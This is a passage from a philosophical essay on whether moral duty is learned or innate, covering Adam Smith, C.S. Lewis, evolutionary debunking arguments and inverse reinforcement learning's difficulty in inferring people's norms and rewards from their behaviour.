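Smith also noticed that mathematicians care less than poets about what the public thinks. Robert Simson and Matthew Stewart, the two greatest mathematicians he had known, never seemed uneasy when people ignored their work. The playwright Racine, however, was so disgusted by the cool reception of his *Phèdre* that he decided to stop writing for the stage. Smith's explanation was that we need other people's judgment more when we are less certain of our own, and a poet can hardly ever be sure that a poem is good, while a mathematician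 can be sure that a proof is right.

If this is right, we value approval partly as evidence. If a student gets top marks because the examiner mixed up two papers, those marks give her no reason to think she understands chemistry. Ordinary rewards don't work like this, since a sweet tastes the same whether or not you deserved it.

A defender of the approval account could borrow Smith's own description of conscience. We imagine how an impartial and well-informed spectator would see us, and feel in advance the praise or blame that people would give if they knew the truth. So undeserved praise might disappoint us because we imagine being found out, and the murderer's remorse might be a dread of blame from people he will never face.

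This is a good reply, but it changes the theory. The approval that matters now comes from an imaginary person who knows all the facts and takes nobody's side, but most of the people who train a child are neither well informed nor impartial. Smith thought that our standard for this person comes partly from admiration. We admire certain people, want to be like them, and so have to look at ourselves as we look at them. That process could begin with approval and still end in a desire for something other than approval.

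### The sense of should

Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021), in *The sense of should*, start from Smith's distinction but explain obligation without appealing to approval. They ask why people stifle a cough in a quiet hallway, or wait until a lecture ends to go to the toilet, when nobody has threatened to punish them. They answer that upsetting other people's expectations makes those people harder to predict.

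Suppose Bob expects Amelia to do one thing and she does another. Bob learns from the surprise, so he may start to behave differently. Amelia did not see this coming, and now she is surprised in turn. In simplified form:

Amelia's surprise ∝ |b − p|

Here b is what Amelia does, p is what Bob predicted she would do, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap matters. Theriault and colleagues argue that the brain uses energy to deal with surprises, and that the bodily arousal they cause often feels unpleasant. With experience, Amelia starts to feel anxious when she just thinks about doing something Bob doesn't expect, and this anxiety is the "sense of should".

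On this account, children need memory, general learning and other people, but no inborn rules or special mechanism for learning norms. It also doesn't require anyone to punish Amelia on purpose, so it would avoid the puzzle of why people bother to enforce norms.

Some evidence from economic games fits the theory. In one game, an investor can give money to a trustee. The money multiplies, and the trustee can return any amount or none. Trustees generally returned about as much as they thought the investor expected. But they may also have thought that amount was fair, so the game doesn't establish that this expectation alone motivated them.

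The theory's main weakness is that "expect" has two meanings. I can expect you to be late, meaning that I predict it, or expect you to be on time, meaning that I think you should be. The p in the formula is a prediction. If a man has been late to everything for ten years, his friends predict he will be late again, and he would surprise them by being on time. The formula therefore implies that he feels some pressure to be late. It seems much more likely that he feels he ought to be on time.

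### An anonymous helper and an unpopular reformer

A woman who finds a wallet full of cash and posts it anonymously to its owner can expect no thanks. Theriault and colleagues argue that helping needs no repayment, because doing what others expect keeps one's surroundings predictable. But nobody knows that she has the wallet, so keeping it would not have made anyone harder to predict. They could say that she has carried over a habit from situations where people were watching, like a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food when it is full.

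Habit doesn't explain why she left her name off the parcel, when signing it could have brought her the owner's thanks. Someone who explains duty as a desire for approval could say that she imagines people admiring her modesty. That may be true of some donors, but if a desire for approval explains both signing the parcel and not signing it, we need another way to find out how much she wants approval.

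Smith suggests a way to test whether wanting to be praiseworthy is just a form of wanting praise. He observed that some people hardly care about praise once they are satisfied they deserve it, while others care much more about the praise. If the first desire is just a form of the second, people who return wallets anonymously should also tend to enjoy compliments most and take criticism hardest. If Smith is right that the desires are distinct, many of them will not.

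A reformer is a harder case. A merchant in an eighteenth-century slave port might tell his neighbours that the trade is wicked, and lose his customers and most of his friends. He can't be seeking the approval of the people around him, and he isn't doing what they expect.

Theriault and colleagues accept this. They use "moral obligation" for cases where a personal value moves someone to act against other people's expectations, and do not try to explain it. Their theory is therefore about a different and more common feeling than the one that interested Lewis.

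They do offer an explanation of when people resist an unjust society. People will put up with a great deal if life is predictable, but oppression can make life unpredictable for those at the bottom. They quote Martin Luther King's description of black life in the American South as "never quite knowing what to expect next". This could explain why enslaved people would rebel, since they have little stability to lose. But the merchant gives up a comfortable and predictable life, so the theory explains his behaviour less well than that of his neighbours.

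The merchant may still want the approval of those he admires, such as a dead preacher, friends in another town, or God. That desire could explain his sense of duty if he admired the preacher first and then adopted his opinions. But if he admires the preacher because the preacher was right about slavery, he must already have made up his mind about slavery.

Smith admits that we become less sure of our own conscience when everyone else loudly condemns us. He describes Jean Calas, whom the authorities in Toulouse executed for murdering his own son, though he was innocent. Just before he died, Calas asked the monk who was urging him to confess whether he too could believe him guilty. His need to ask shows that his conscience depended at least partly on other people.

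The merchant's case is good evidence that thinking you ought to do something is different from expecting your neighbours to approve. It is much weaker evidence that his sense of duty wasn't learned. His parents may have taught him to treat others as he would want them to treat him, and he may have realised that this rule applied to the people in the ships. Whether he is right about slavery is a separate question from how he came to his view.

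### A motive of its own

If duty is more than expected approval, it might be a separate kind of motive. The philosopher Daniel Kelly's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* begins with a woman who loves driving fast but keeps to 55 miles an hour to avoid a ticket. Once she knows there are no police on the road, she speeds up, so she has not internalised the limit. Kelly also mentions rules that people choose for themselves, such as a decision to stop drinking, and thinks these may depend on different psychological mechanisms.

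Kelly sets out four views about where the motive to follow an internalised norm comes from. It may get its force from basic emotions such as anger, disgust and shame. It may draw on a wider range of sources, including desires and children's tendency to imitate. It may come from simple good and bad feelings, which is roughly what Theriault and colleagues think. Or it may be basic, so that people want to follow norms the way they want food, and no other motive explains it. Kelly does not choose between these views. He thinks researchers could establish the last one only by ruling out the other sources, or perhaps by finding a similar motive in other animals.

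The last view seems the most favourable to Lewis, because it makes duty different from every other desire. But natural selection could have produced such a motive, which would make it the kind of instinct he said the moral law was not. His arguments do not rule this out, because a basic desire to follow norms would be distinct from both the wish to help and the wish to stay safe. It could strengthen the weaker of the two, and it could lead someone to fight on one occasion and keep the peace on another.

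### If the teacher says it's all right

The psychologist Elliot Turiel devised a way to test whether young children distinguish duty from obedience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, he and his collaborators began in the 1970s to ask children about acts such as hitting another child or wearing pyjamas to school. In the usual version, a child first says whether the act is wrong and how serious it is. The researcher then asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or if it happened at a school somewhere else.

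Children tend to say that wearing pyjamas would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be wrong. They also treat hitting as more serious, and explain that it hurts. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Moral Development*, children begin making these judgments at about age three. A meta-analysis of 18 studies of 2,707 children, with an average age of seven, found a moderate difference between the two kinds of judgment.

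This result counts against a very simple reinforcement account, in which "wrong" means "what grown-ups punish". If that were all a child had learned, she should think hitting is all right when the teacher permits it. Kumar (2015), in *Moral judgment as a natural kind*, argues that people think of moral wrongs as serious, general, objective and independent of authority. A small child who contradicts an imaginary teacher seems to have a moral standard, not merely a rule she obeys.

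She could have learned the difference, however. When one child hits another, the victim usually cries, whatever the teacher has said, whereas pyjamas cause trouble only where somebody objects to them. Cushman describes a theory by the psychologist James Blair in which other people's distress is unpleasant from the start, and children come to dislike the actions that usually cause it. The rule against hitting would then be learned, but from an innate aversion. Habit alone would not explain the difference, since a child who has put on proper clothes every morning for years might also feel odd about pyjamas, yet she says that they would be fine.

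Later research has made the distinction look less clear. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues reported in 2007 that people were much more willing to accept a ship's officer whipping a drunken sailor if it happened 300 years ago, when whipping was customary, than if it happened today. So judgments about harm can depend on local custom. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly reports that most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong, but that cultures differ over using force to defend one's honour or because an authority orders it.

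People also condemn some acts that hurt nobody. In a well-known story, a brother and sister have consensual sex once, in secret, with no chance of pregnancy. Many people say this is wrong but can't say why. According to Cushman, they often suggest harms such as birth defects or family shame, and still condemn the act even when they accept that it did no harm. He thinks they dislike the act itself and then look for a bad outcome to justify the feeling.

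Fairness is another difficulty, and it matters here because so many of Lewis's quarrels are about it. In one American experiment, six- and eight-year-olds judged unfair sharing worse than breaking a convention but not as bad as a typical moral offence. If unfair sharing clearly belonged in the same category as hitting, children should judge the two alike.

Defenders of the distinction can reply that the whipping story is about punishment, and that people may disagree about when a punishment is just without thinking that justice depends on the captain. This reply fits the finding by Sousa and colleagues that people's belief in objective wrongs depends more on injustice than on harm.

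*Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* (2008) contrasts Turiel's tradition, which had by then produced more than 60 papers, with Sripada and Stich's model of how people acquire norms. On their model, a child might store each rule together with the exceptions she sees adults make. If teachers can cancel the rule about pyjamas but nobody ever cancels the rule about hitting, she will answer Turiel's questions as children usually do, without dividing rules into moral and conventional ones. A boy on an eighteenth-century ship would have learned that officers may whip sailors and stored that as an exception to the rule about hitting.

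Schools where teachers hit pupils as punishment would be a good place to compare these explanations. If children learn exceptions from the adults around them, pupils there should be more willing than other pupils to accept hitting by a teacher, and perhaps any hitting that a teacher allows. If they judge by the victim's distress, they should object to both, because a smack from a teacher hurts as much as any other.

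## Whether a standard that is learned can still be true

A child who says that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it thinks the teacher could be mistaken. She may still have learned the standard from her parents, and some of Lewis's listeners thought that would make it a mere convention.

Lewis replies that we also learn the multiplication table at school, which fully answers anyone who thinks people must have made up whatever they learn from teachers. Nobody could have made seven eights equal 55. Being born with a belief would not make it true either. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, notes that the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid put more trust in beliefs that people form naturally, before any instruction. That made sense if God had designed our minds to find the truth, but natural selection does not guarantee that they will.

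Lewis recognised that his reply leaves open whether morality is like multiplication or like the rule of the road. A pupil can check multiplication without trusting her teacher by laying out seven rows of eight pebbles and counting them. Watching the traffic would teach her only that everyone keeps left. It is much less clear what she could count or watch to check that people ought to keep their promises.

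What people learn can also be neither a convention nor a truth. Children in the seventeenth century, for example, learned the false belief that witches could raise storms. Sailors learn to tie a bowline, a knot that somebody invented, but not just any tangle of rope would hold. Moral standards might be like knots in that people invent them, but don't choose what makes them work well or badly.

Lewis classed morality with multiplication for two reasons. The first was that moral codes are similar across societies, which is weak evidence because rules of manners are too. The second was that we think some moral codes are better than others.

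### Two ideas of New York

Lewis argued that anyone who calls one morality better than another is measuring both against a standard that must be different from either. He concluded that this standard is a "Real Morality", independent of what people think. Your idea of New York can be truer than mine, he said, only because New York is a real place. If each of us meant a town in his own head, neither idea could be truer than the other.

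But beliefs about fictional places and people can be right or wrong. Someone who thinks Sherlock Holmes lived in Oxford Street rather than Baker Street is wrong, although Holmes never existed. The standard is the stories Arthur Conan Doyle made up. Lewis is right that a comparison needs a standard, but the standard may still depend on people.

The standard for judging moral progress could be that of whoever is judging. A woman who thinks that her country treats children better than it did in 1840 may be comparing both periods with her own beliefs. Her beliefs differ from the law of 1840 and perhaps from today's law, so she can criticise either. But a Nazi in 1940 could have looked back and seen progress in the same way. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street considers two communities that each use "good" for whatever their own attitudes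 pick out. They would mean different things by the word, so neither could properly accuse the other of a mistake.

Most people want to say more than that about the Nazis. Lewis relied on this, but Mackie could reply that we are claiming more than is true.

Another possible standard is consistency. Street argues that we can test our values only against our other values and the facts. Suppose a man thinks it acceptable to treat foreigners worse than his neighbours, but also thinks that nobody should suffer for something they did not choose. If he thought both beliefs through, he might give up the first. He would then have been wrong by a standard he already held, even if no moral standard exists independently of what people believe.

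The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *On the abolition of man* that Lewis thought all worthy moral reform must come from within traditional morality, which Lewis called the Tao. Such a reformer corrects one part of a morality by appealing to another. But if two moralities are each consistent, we can't use consistency to choose between them. For example, a man who despises weakness in everyone, including himself, might have no inconsistency to correct.

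People can also compare moral codes by how well they serve a purpose. Two villages, for example, might both need their stream to last until autumn. In one, whoever lives upstream takes as much water as he likes, while in the other, families take turns. If the crops in the first village's lower fields die every August, its people can see that their neighbours have the better rule. The facts about the water are as real as New York, but they make one rule better only because both villages want the crops to live, and the Nazis and their victims had no such purpose in common.

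These alternatives let us speak of moral progress without a morality that is independent of everyone's attitudes, but they don't rule one out. Someone who thinks the Nazis would have been wrong even if they had been consistent and achieved their purposes is relying on more than these alternatives provide, and Lewis could fairly say that most of his listeners held this view.

### Beliefs we would have held anyway

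The listeners who wrote to Lewis could have made the better objection that, even if a learned standard could be true, the way we learned it might leave us with no reason to think it is.

Learning where a belief came from can be a reason to give it up if nothing else supports it, but it does not refute a belief that has independent reasons behind it. Kahane mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if this is correct, it does not refute Marx, who gave reasons for his views. But someone who forms a belief by flipping a coin, and has no other evidence for it, should give it up once she remembers how she formed it.

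The philosopher Richard Joyce describes a man called John who is paranoid about a woman called Sally. He would believe that she was out to get him whatever she did. We can compare him with a more sensible man by using a rule for updating odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the belief if it is true ÷ chance of the belief if it is false)

John is certain to suspect Sally whether or not she is plotting against him, so his suspicion should not change our opinion of her. Suppose the sensible man would be suspicious 90 per cent of the time if she were plotting against him and 30 per cent of the time if she weren't. His suspicion is then three times as likely if there is a plot, so if we began by thinking a plot as likely as not, it should make us 75 per cent confident that there is one.

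Joyce thinks that our moral beliefs are like John's. *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a set of lecture notes on metaethics, gives his argument in steps, which in slightly shortened form are:

1. People evolved to make moral judgments because such judgments helped our ancestors to reproduce.
2. The judgments would have helped even if they had not been true.
3. So we would have evolved to make them even if they had not been true.
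4. So our moral judgments are unjustified.

The second step is essential. Our ability to judge distances presumably helped our ancestors too, but only because they often judged distances correctly.

Street defends something like the second step by comparing two explanations of why people think they should care for their children. The first is that the belief is true, and our ancestors did well because they could recognise moral truths. The second is that people who had the belief looked after their children and so left more descendants. The second explanation is simpler and needs no moral truths. It also explains why people tend to favour their own group, which many of us now think is unjust, and why hardly anyone thinks that something being purple is a reason to scream at it.

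She argues against moral realism, the view that some moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes. If realists say that natural selection had nothing to do with moral truth, they must admit that we could be right only by luck, like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides carry the boat. If they say instead that selection favoured people who could see moral truths, they have to defend the worse of the two explanations.

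None of this shows that our moral beliefs are false. As Kahane points out, people on both sides of a dispute might have formed their beliefs in an unreliable way, and they cannot both be wrong if one says yes and the other says no. Joyce argues that our moral beliefs are probably false, but this requires a separate reason to doubt that moral demands exist. The lecture notes include the objection that if that reason is good, he doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

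### Why learned standards are no safer

This problem may arise even if children learn morality from other people. Street says that her dilemma is "not distinctly Darwinian". Any good explanation of our values that did not mention moral truth would cause the same difficulty. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises doubts about the evolutionary stories that Street and Joyce tell, and the evidence from children leaves a great deal for learning to explain. But *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism* argues that doubts about the usual evolutionary stories can support a different debunking argument.

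*Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?* (McKay, 2023) gives two reasons why appealing to culture does not help defend moral knowledge. First, moral beliefs can spread for reasons unrelated to their truth. A belief that contraception is wrong may spread because those who hold it have more children, and a belief in equal access to education may spread because it makes a society richer. Second, if we learned our standards from our ancestors, we depend on them having got those standards right, and they had no better access to moral truth than we do.

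Sanctions taught the simulated berry-pickers to avoid a harmless berry as well as a poisonous one, and taught the children in two imagined playgrounds opposite rules about sweets. But teachers use praise and blame to teach multiplication too, so social reinforcement is not a problem in itself. A teacher who praises "56" for 7 × 8 can check the answer by counting pebbles, and so could the person who taught her. If people had only ever praised the answers their parents praised, and nobody had ever counted, a pupil would have no reason to trust the multiplication table. The objection to learned morality is that nobody may ever have checked moral standards in a comparable way.

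One answer is that people can check their morals by thinking about them. The philosopher William FitzPatrick, whom McKay discusses, argues that we can come to see that a practice is wrong by grasping what makes it wrong, such as its cruelty. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that if we sometimes recognise moral reasons, an explanation of our moral beliefs that mentions only scientific causes will be incomplete, as it would be for a competent mathematician's beliefs. McKay replies that moral reasoning has to start from moral feelings that evolution or culture gave us, and that if those feelings are unreliable, reasoning cannot fix them, just as a scientist cannot turn bad data into good data by thinking hard about it.

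This conclusion does not follow if some of the starting points are sound, because reflection might then expose the unsound ones. But the reply is right that careful thought does not guarantee truth. A seventeenth-century judge could have thought very carefully about what witches deserve while wrongly assuming that witches existed.

### Two clocks that agree

In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) accepts that realists need to explain why our moral beliefs would match moral truths that did not cause them. He proposes that survival links the beliefs and the truths in a "pre-established harmony", like that between two clocks that agree because the same clockmaker set them both. Natural selection favours beliefs that help people survive, such as the belief that parents should feed their children. If survival is also good, at least to some extent, many of those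 beliefs will be true.

Philosophers call this a third-factor reply. *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, published by Moral Apologetics, describes another version, in which Erik Wielenberg uses mental abilities such as reason as the link. These abilities helped our ancestors survive and enable people to believe that they have rights. He argues that if rights exist, any creature with certain mental abilities has them, so a creature that can wonder whether it has rights would be correct to think that it does.

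A similar reply is available for learned standards. Groups tend to keep rules that help their members live together. If living together peacefully is good, many of the rules they teach will be good. This reply would not support every rule, such as a taboo on eating a harmless berry.

The obvious objection is that Enoch assumes that survival is good, which natural selection would have led us to believe whether or not it was true. McKay says that a colour-blind person cannot restore her trust in her colour judgments by appealing to her colour vision. Enoch's defenders can answer that we also have to use our eyes to study how eyes evolved. This is true, but we can check what we see by touching it, and morality has no obvious equivalent. So if someone already has some reason to think survival is good, the third-factor reply shows how her other moral beliefs could be reliable, but it does not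 supply that reason.

### Lions and numbers

Joyce agrees that his argument would fail if it also discredited the belief that 1 + 1 = 2. He thinks it doesn't, because we cannot explain how that belief helped our ancestors without assuming it is true. If one lion is behind the left bush and another is behind the right, a person who thinks one lion plus one lion makes zero lions is likely to get eaten.

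Justin Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, replies that the fact that matters to this person is about lions. We can state it without mentioning numbers as objects: there is a lion on the left, a different one on the right, and no others. This is a matter of logic, whereas "1 + 1 = 2" is a claim about numbers, and believing it could have been useful even if there were no numbers. He concludes that if the debunking argument works against morality, it also works against mathematics. Carlsmith thinks our lack of access to moral facts is the strongest objection to moral realism, but that mathematics faces much the same problem.

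This parallel gives Lewis some support, since few people will give up arithmetic. But it does not show how we know arithmetic or morality, and counting pebbles is still a better check on a sum than any we have on whether we should keep promises.

Clarke-Doane also argues that evolution could make our basic moral beliefs more secure. Suppose that these beliefs, like mathematical truths, could not have been false, and that evolution was bound to give them to us. Then we could not easily have been wrong. His argument depends on the principle that learning where our beliefs came from can undermine all of them only by giving us reason to think that we could easily have been wrong or would have believed them even if they were false. He admits that this principle is uncertain.

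If he is right, learned standards are more open to doubt than innate ones. No child had to grow up in the playground where 40 per cent of children objected to taking sweets. A child who learns that she would have believed the opposite in the playground next door has a reason to doubt her belief. She would not have that reason if all children developed the same belief.

Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, points out a difference between morality and mathematics that Lewis did not consider. In pure mathematics, geometers can accept Euclid's rule about parallel lines in one system and reject it in another, and neither system is mistaken. But anyone on the footbridge must either push the man or leave him alone. Even if pushing him were "right" in one moral system and "wrong" in another, the person would still have to decide what to do. Clarke-Doane concludes that practical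 questions are objective in a way that mathematical questions are not, and that we can explain this only if practical questions do not have factual answers. Lewis would have welcomed the idea that practical questions are objective but strongly rejected the idea that they have no factual answers.

### Truths that depend on us

Street responds by giving up realism. On the constructivist view she describes, a moral judgment is true for someone if it would survive a thorough comparison with the rest of their values. On this view, breaking our bones is bad because we evolved to think so and the belief survives that comparison. It is then no coincidence that our moral beliefs are often true, because moral truths depend on those beliefs.

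Street's view removes the debunking problem, but it has a consequence that Lewis would have rejected. Charles Darwin imagined that if people had evolved to live like bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. On Street's view, if that belief survived comparison with all their other values, it would be true for them.

Clarke-Doane also doubts that debunking gives us a reason to prefer constructivism. If we learn that the man who told us about a new species of bird is a pathological liar, we stop believing the species exists, but we don't conclude that facts about birds depend on our attitudes.

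Kahane points out that debunking arguments have force only if moral truth is independent of us. A driver who finds out he keeps left only because an instructor taught him to has no reason to start keeping right. The question Lewis's correspondents asked is therefore disturbing only if morality is supposed to be more than a convention, as Lewis believed.

### What an origin can tell us

Where a belief came from can weaken the evidence for it without showing that it is false. Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who says that if evolution would have given us all an attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that we all have it is no reason to think it justified. The same is true if every society has to teach a rule to survive. This weakens Lewis's appeal to the similarity of moral codes, even where the codes are similar.

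Few causes of belief are as unreliable as John's paranoia, and moral beliefs have many causes. Kahane thinks if evolution has influenced some of them more than others, we should lose confidence in each in proportion to that influence. In the eighteenth-century slave port, merchants who made money from the trade would probably have thought it permissible whether it was or not, so their agreement is very weak evidence that it was. The merchant who condemned it lost his customers, so profit does not explain his opinion. He might have been influenced by something else equally unrelated to the truth, such as wanting to please a preacher, but we have at least one fewer reason to distrust him.

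People may be tempted to use this method only on other people's beliefs. The philosopher Joshua Greene suggests that we may feel little for starving children far away because our ancestors never met anyone so distant, and he doubts that this can excuse us for ignoring them. Kahane replies that evolution also explains why we care about children nearby. Its influence on both feelings could be a reason to care about all children or about none. To choose between these, we need a moral belief that we trust for some other reason.

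## Whether norms can be worked out from behaviour alone

Anyone who joins a group, including a machine that works among people, needs to know what its members expect, whether or not their standards are true. Lewis gave a reason to doubt that watching what people do would be a way to find out. He ended his opening chapter by observing that people think they ought to behave in a certain way and don't behave that way. He later compared people with falling stones. Someone who dropped enough stones could work out the law of gravity, because it only describes what stones do, but the moral law describes what people ought to do and often don't, so a complete record of their conduct would not be a record of the law.

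The same is true of less serious rules. A visitor who tried to work out the speed limit on a British motorway by timing the cars might easily conclude that it was 75 miles an hour, when it is 70.

### From choices to rewards

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how computer scientists and economists separately developed ways to infer people's rewards from their choices and arrived at similar mathematics. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning, and the usual procedure goes like this:

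1. List the situations a person can be in, called states, and the actions open to them in each. Outside a bakery, the state might be "six people waiting", and the actions might be "go to the back" and "push in".
2. Describe how each action changes the state. Someone who pushes in gets bread sooner and may also get an earful.
3. Suppose that each action in each state gives the person some amount of reward, which the observer cannot see.
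4. Work out what each action is worth in the long run. This value, Q, is the reward now plus the expected value of whatever follows, with later rewards counting for less.
5. Assume a link between Q and what the person chooses.
6. Search for the rewards that make the person's actual choices most likely.

The observer cannot get from choices to rewards without the fifth step. The simplest assumption is that people always choose the action with the highest Q, but then a single slip would contradict the whole model. Researchers usually assume instead that better actions are only more likely:

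chance of choosing an action = e^(Q of that action) ÷ sum of e^Q over all the available actions

With two actions, this becomes the logistic formula for the man on the bank, where V is the difference between the two Q values.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) derives this rule in two ways. In the first, people always choose what is best for them at that moment, but the value of each action includes a random amount that the observer can't see, such as the effect of a passing mood. If these amounts follow a certain skewed bell curve, the result is exactly this rule. In the second, people choose partly at random because the model includes a bonus for being unpredictable. Both models predict the same choices, so nobody could tell from the choices which model was correct.

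For some purposes, the reasons behind people's behaviour don't matter. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh time, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved overall route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. A cyclist who hates hills and a cyclist with a bad knee may want the same route, and the program can suggest it without any information about their reasons.

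### Many rewards for the same behaviour

An observer with unlimited data might still be unable to single out one reward. Researchers have known about this problem, called identifiability, from the start. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which introduced the method in 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out the full set of rewards that would make a given way of behaving the best possible. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because all behaviour is then equally good.

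Other rewards in the set look more reasonable. Suppose a model gives a man an extra point for joining a queue, then takes back a little more than a point when he leaves, to make up for the delay. His best plan is the same as before, but anyone who read the rewards literally would think he enjoyed joining queues. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that this ambiguity remains even when people choose partly at random.

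Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward does not change which of two things a person prefers. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that observing behaviour under the same reward in sufficiently different environments can remove some of the rest. A cyclist who avoids hills on an ordinary bicycle but not on an electric one probably dislikes effort, not heights. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the rewards are used for.

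### Wants and mistakes

People also make mistakes, which is a worse problem for inferring what they want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward, which is what they want, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all of the person's biases and errors. Their proof assumes an observer who already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observation could not help.

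The first result is that a person's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward. The proof takes one line: any reward fits the behaviour perfectly when paired with a planner that ignores rewards and simply produces that behaviour.

Suppose a man pushes in whenever nobody is looking. Most of us would say that he wants his bread soon and doesn't want a scolding. But his behaviour also fits these explanations:

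- He wants nothing, and just follows a fixed routine.
- At every moment, he wants to do exactly what he is doing.
- At every moment, he wants to do anything except what he is doing, and he unfailingly makes the worst choice.

Although these explanations are silly, we can't rule them out by preferring the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the man's behaviour. The silly ones contain very little else, so no rival can be much shorter. Simplicity also can't separate the sensible explanation from its exact opposite, in which the man wants late bread and scoldings but consistently plans as if he wanted the reverse, because the opposite needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

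These results assume a programming language in which such small changes are easy to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the silly ones because it would have to specify each of our biases in detail. In one of their examples, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

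People constantly infer what others want, and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation and that go beyond a preference for simplicity. This is a version of the argument from poverty of the stimulus, but it relies on a proof instead of a guess about how much children hear. Like that argument, it doesn't show that anything inborn is specific to morality, since the assumptions could be as general as "people blunder more when they are tired". A child also has evidence that the observer in the proof lacks, because she knows what it is like to want bread and be kept waiting for it.

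A machine's builders have to supply such assumptions themselves. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these assumptions will always be partly wrong. In most models, for example, people discount the future at a steady rate, but there is a lot of evidence that real people give extra weight to the present. A man might sincerely plan to wait his turn tomorrow and then push in when tomorrow comes. A model with steady discounting could explain this only as a change in what he wants or as a slip. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which wrong assumptions about people led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and better assumptions reduced those errors.

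Some researchers try to allow for error directly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a method for training language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. It estimates how rational a person is likely to be when giving each rating and gives the less rational ratings less weight. This should help if the estimates are good, but researchers could not confirm that from the ratings alone.

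### Two bakeries

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, show that a simple bias can stay completely hidden. Suppose a woman tries two bakeries and gradually learns which to prefer. The first sells a good loaf 80 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. She recognises every good loaf but mistakes half the bad ones for good, so she thinks the first bakery's bread is good 90 per cent of the time (80 plus half of 20) and the second's 70 per cent (40 plus half of 60).

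An unbiased woman in another town might have two bakeries that really do sell good loaves 90 and 70 per cent of the time. If she starts with the same expectations as the biased woman and learns in the same way, any given sequence of visits is as likely for one as for the other. An observer who sees where each woman shops, but not how the bread tastes, could do no better than chance at picking out the biased one, even after years.

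The observer may do better by interfering. Biechy and colleagues consider a customer with confirmation bias: the more she trusts the bakery, the more she discounts bad loaves. If the observer secretly gives her one bad loaf after another, an unbiased customer will eventually go elsewhere, but a biased one who started out confident enough in the bakery will probably keep coming back. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of bad loaves can make this test for bias as reliable as the observer likes.

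The test does not reveal every bias. A customer who overlooks some good loaves but recognises every bad one will react to a run of bad loaves as an unbiased customer would. Biechy and colleagues also leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching. People may also object to a machine that gives them bad loaves to find out what they think of it.

### A queue of baskets

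Customers at one bakery arrive before it opens, leave their baskets in a line to keep their places, and walk away. A newcomer can put her basket at the back and wait her turn, or slip it in near the front. A machine uses a camera that none of them knows about to record what they do. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Situation | Newcomers who wait their turn | Odds of waiting | Log-odds |
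|---|---|---|---|
| Other customers watching | 90 in 100 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| Nobody watching | 60 in 100 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |

If choice follows the logistic rule, the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) equal V, the value of waiting minus the value of pushing in. The difference between 2.20 and 0.41 is 1.79, which is the machine's estimate of how much being watched adds to the value of waiting.

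The estimate can be wrong if the situations being compared differ in other ways. For example, if the street is usually empty at six in the morning, when people are rushing for a train, part of the 1.79 comes from their hurry. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, warns that when a model omits something relevant, the rewards it learns may include the effects of people's beliefs and constraints.

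The number 1.79 also has no meaning until we compare it with something, because its size depends on how much randomness the model assumes. If an extra minute's wait lowered the log-odds by 0.2, we could say that being watched matters about as much as nine minutes of waiting.

Even then, we wouldn't know why being watched matters. People may fear a scolding or like doing what others do. In the economic model in *Estimating Social Norm Complementarities* (2026), a single term can stand for either sanctions or the benefits of conforming, and the two versions are equivalent. Some customers may also care more about other people's time when they can see those people's faces. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* reports that standard methods confuse concern for others with what a person wants for themselves.

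The remaining 0.41 is harder still to interpret. It is tempting to call it conscience, since nobody is watching, but quite different customers could produce it:

| Customer | Convenience | Habit | Conscience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In no hurry, and enjoys a stroll | +0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| In a hurry, but always goes to the back | −1.59 | +2.00 | 0 | 0.41 |
| In a hurry, but thinks pushing in is wrong | −1.59 | 0 | +2.00 | 0.41 |

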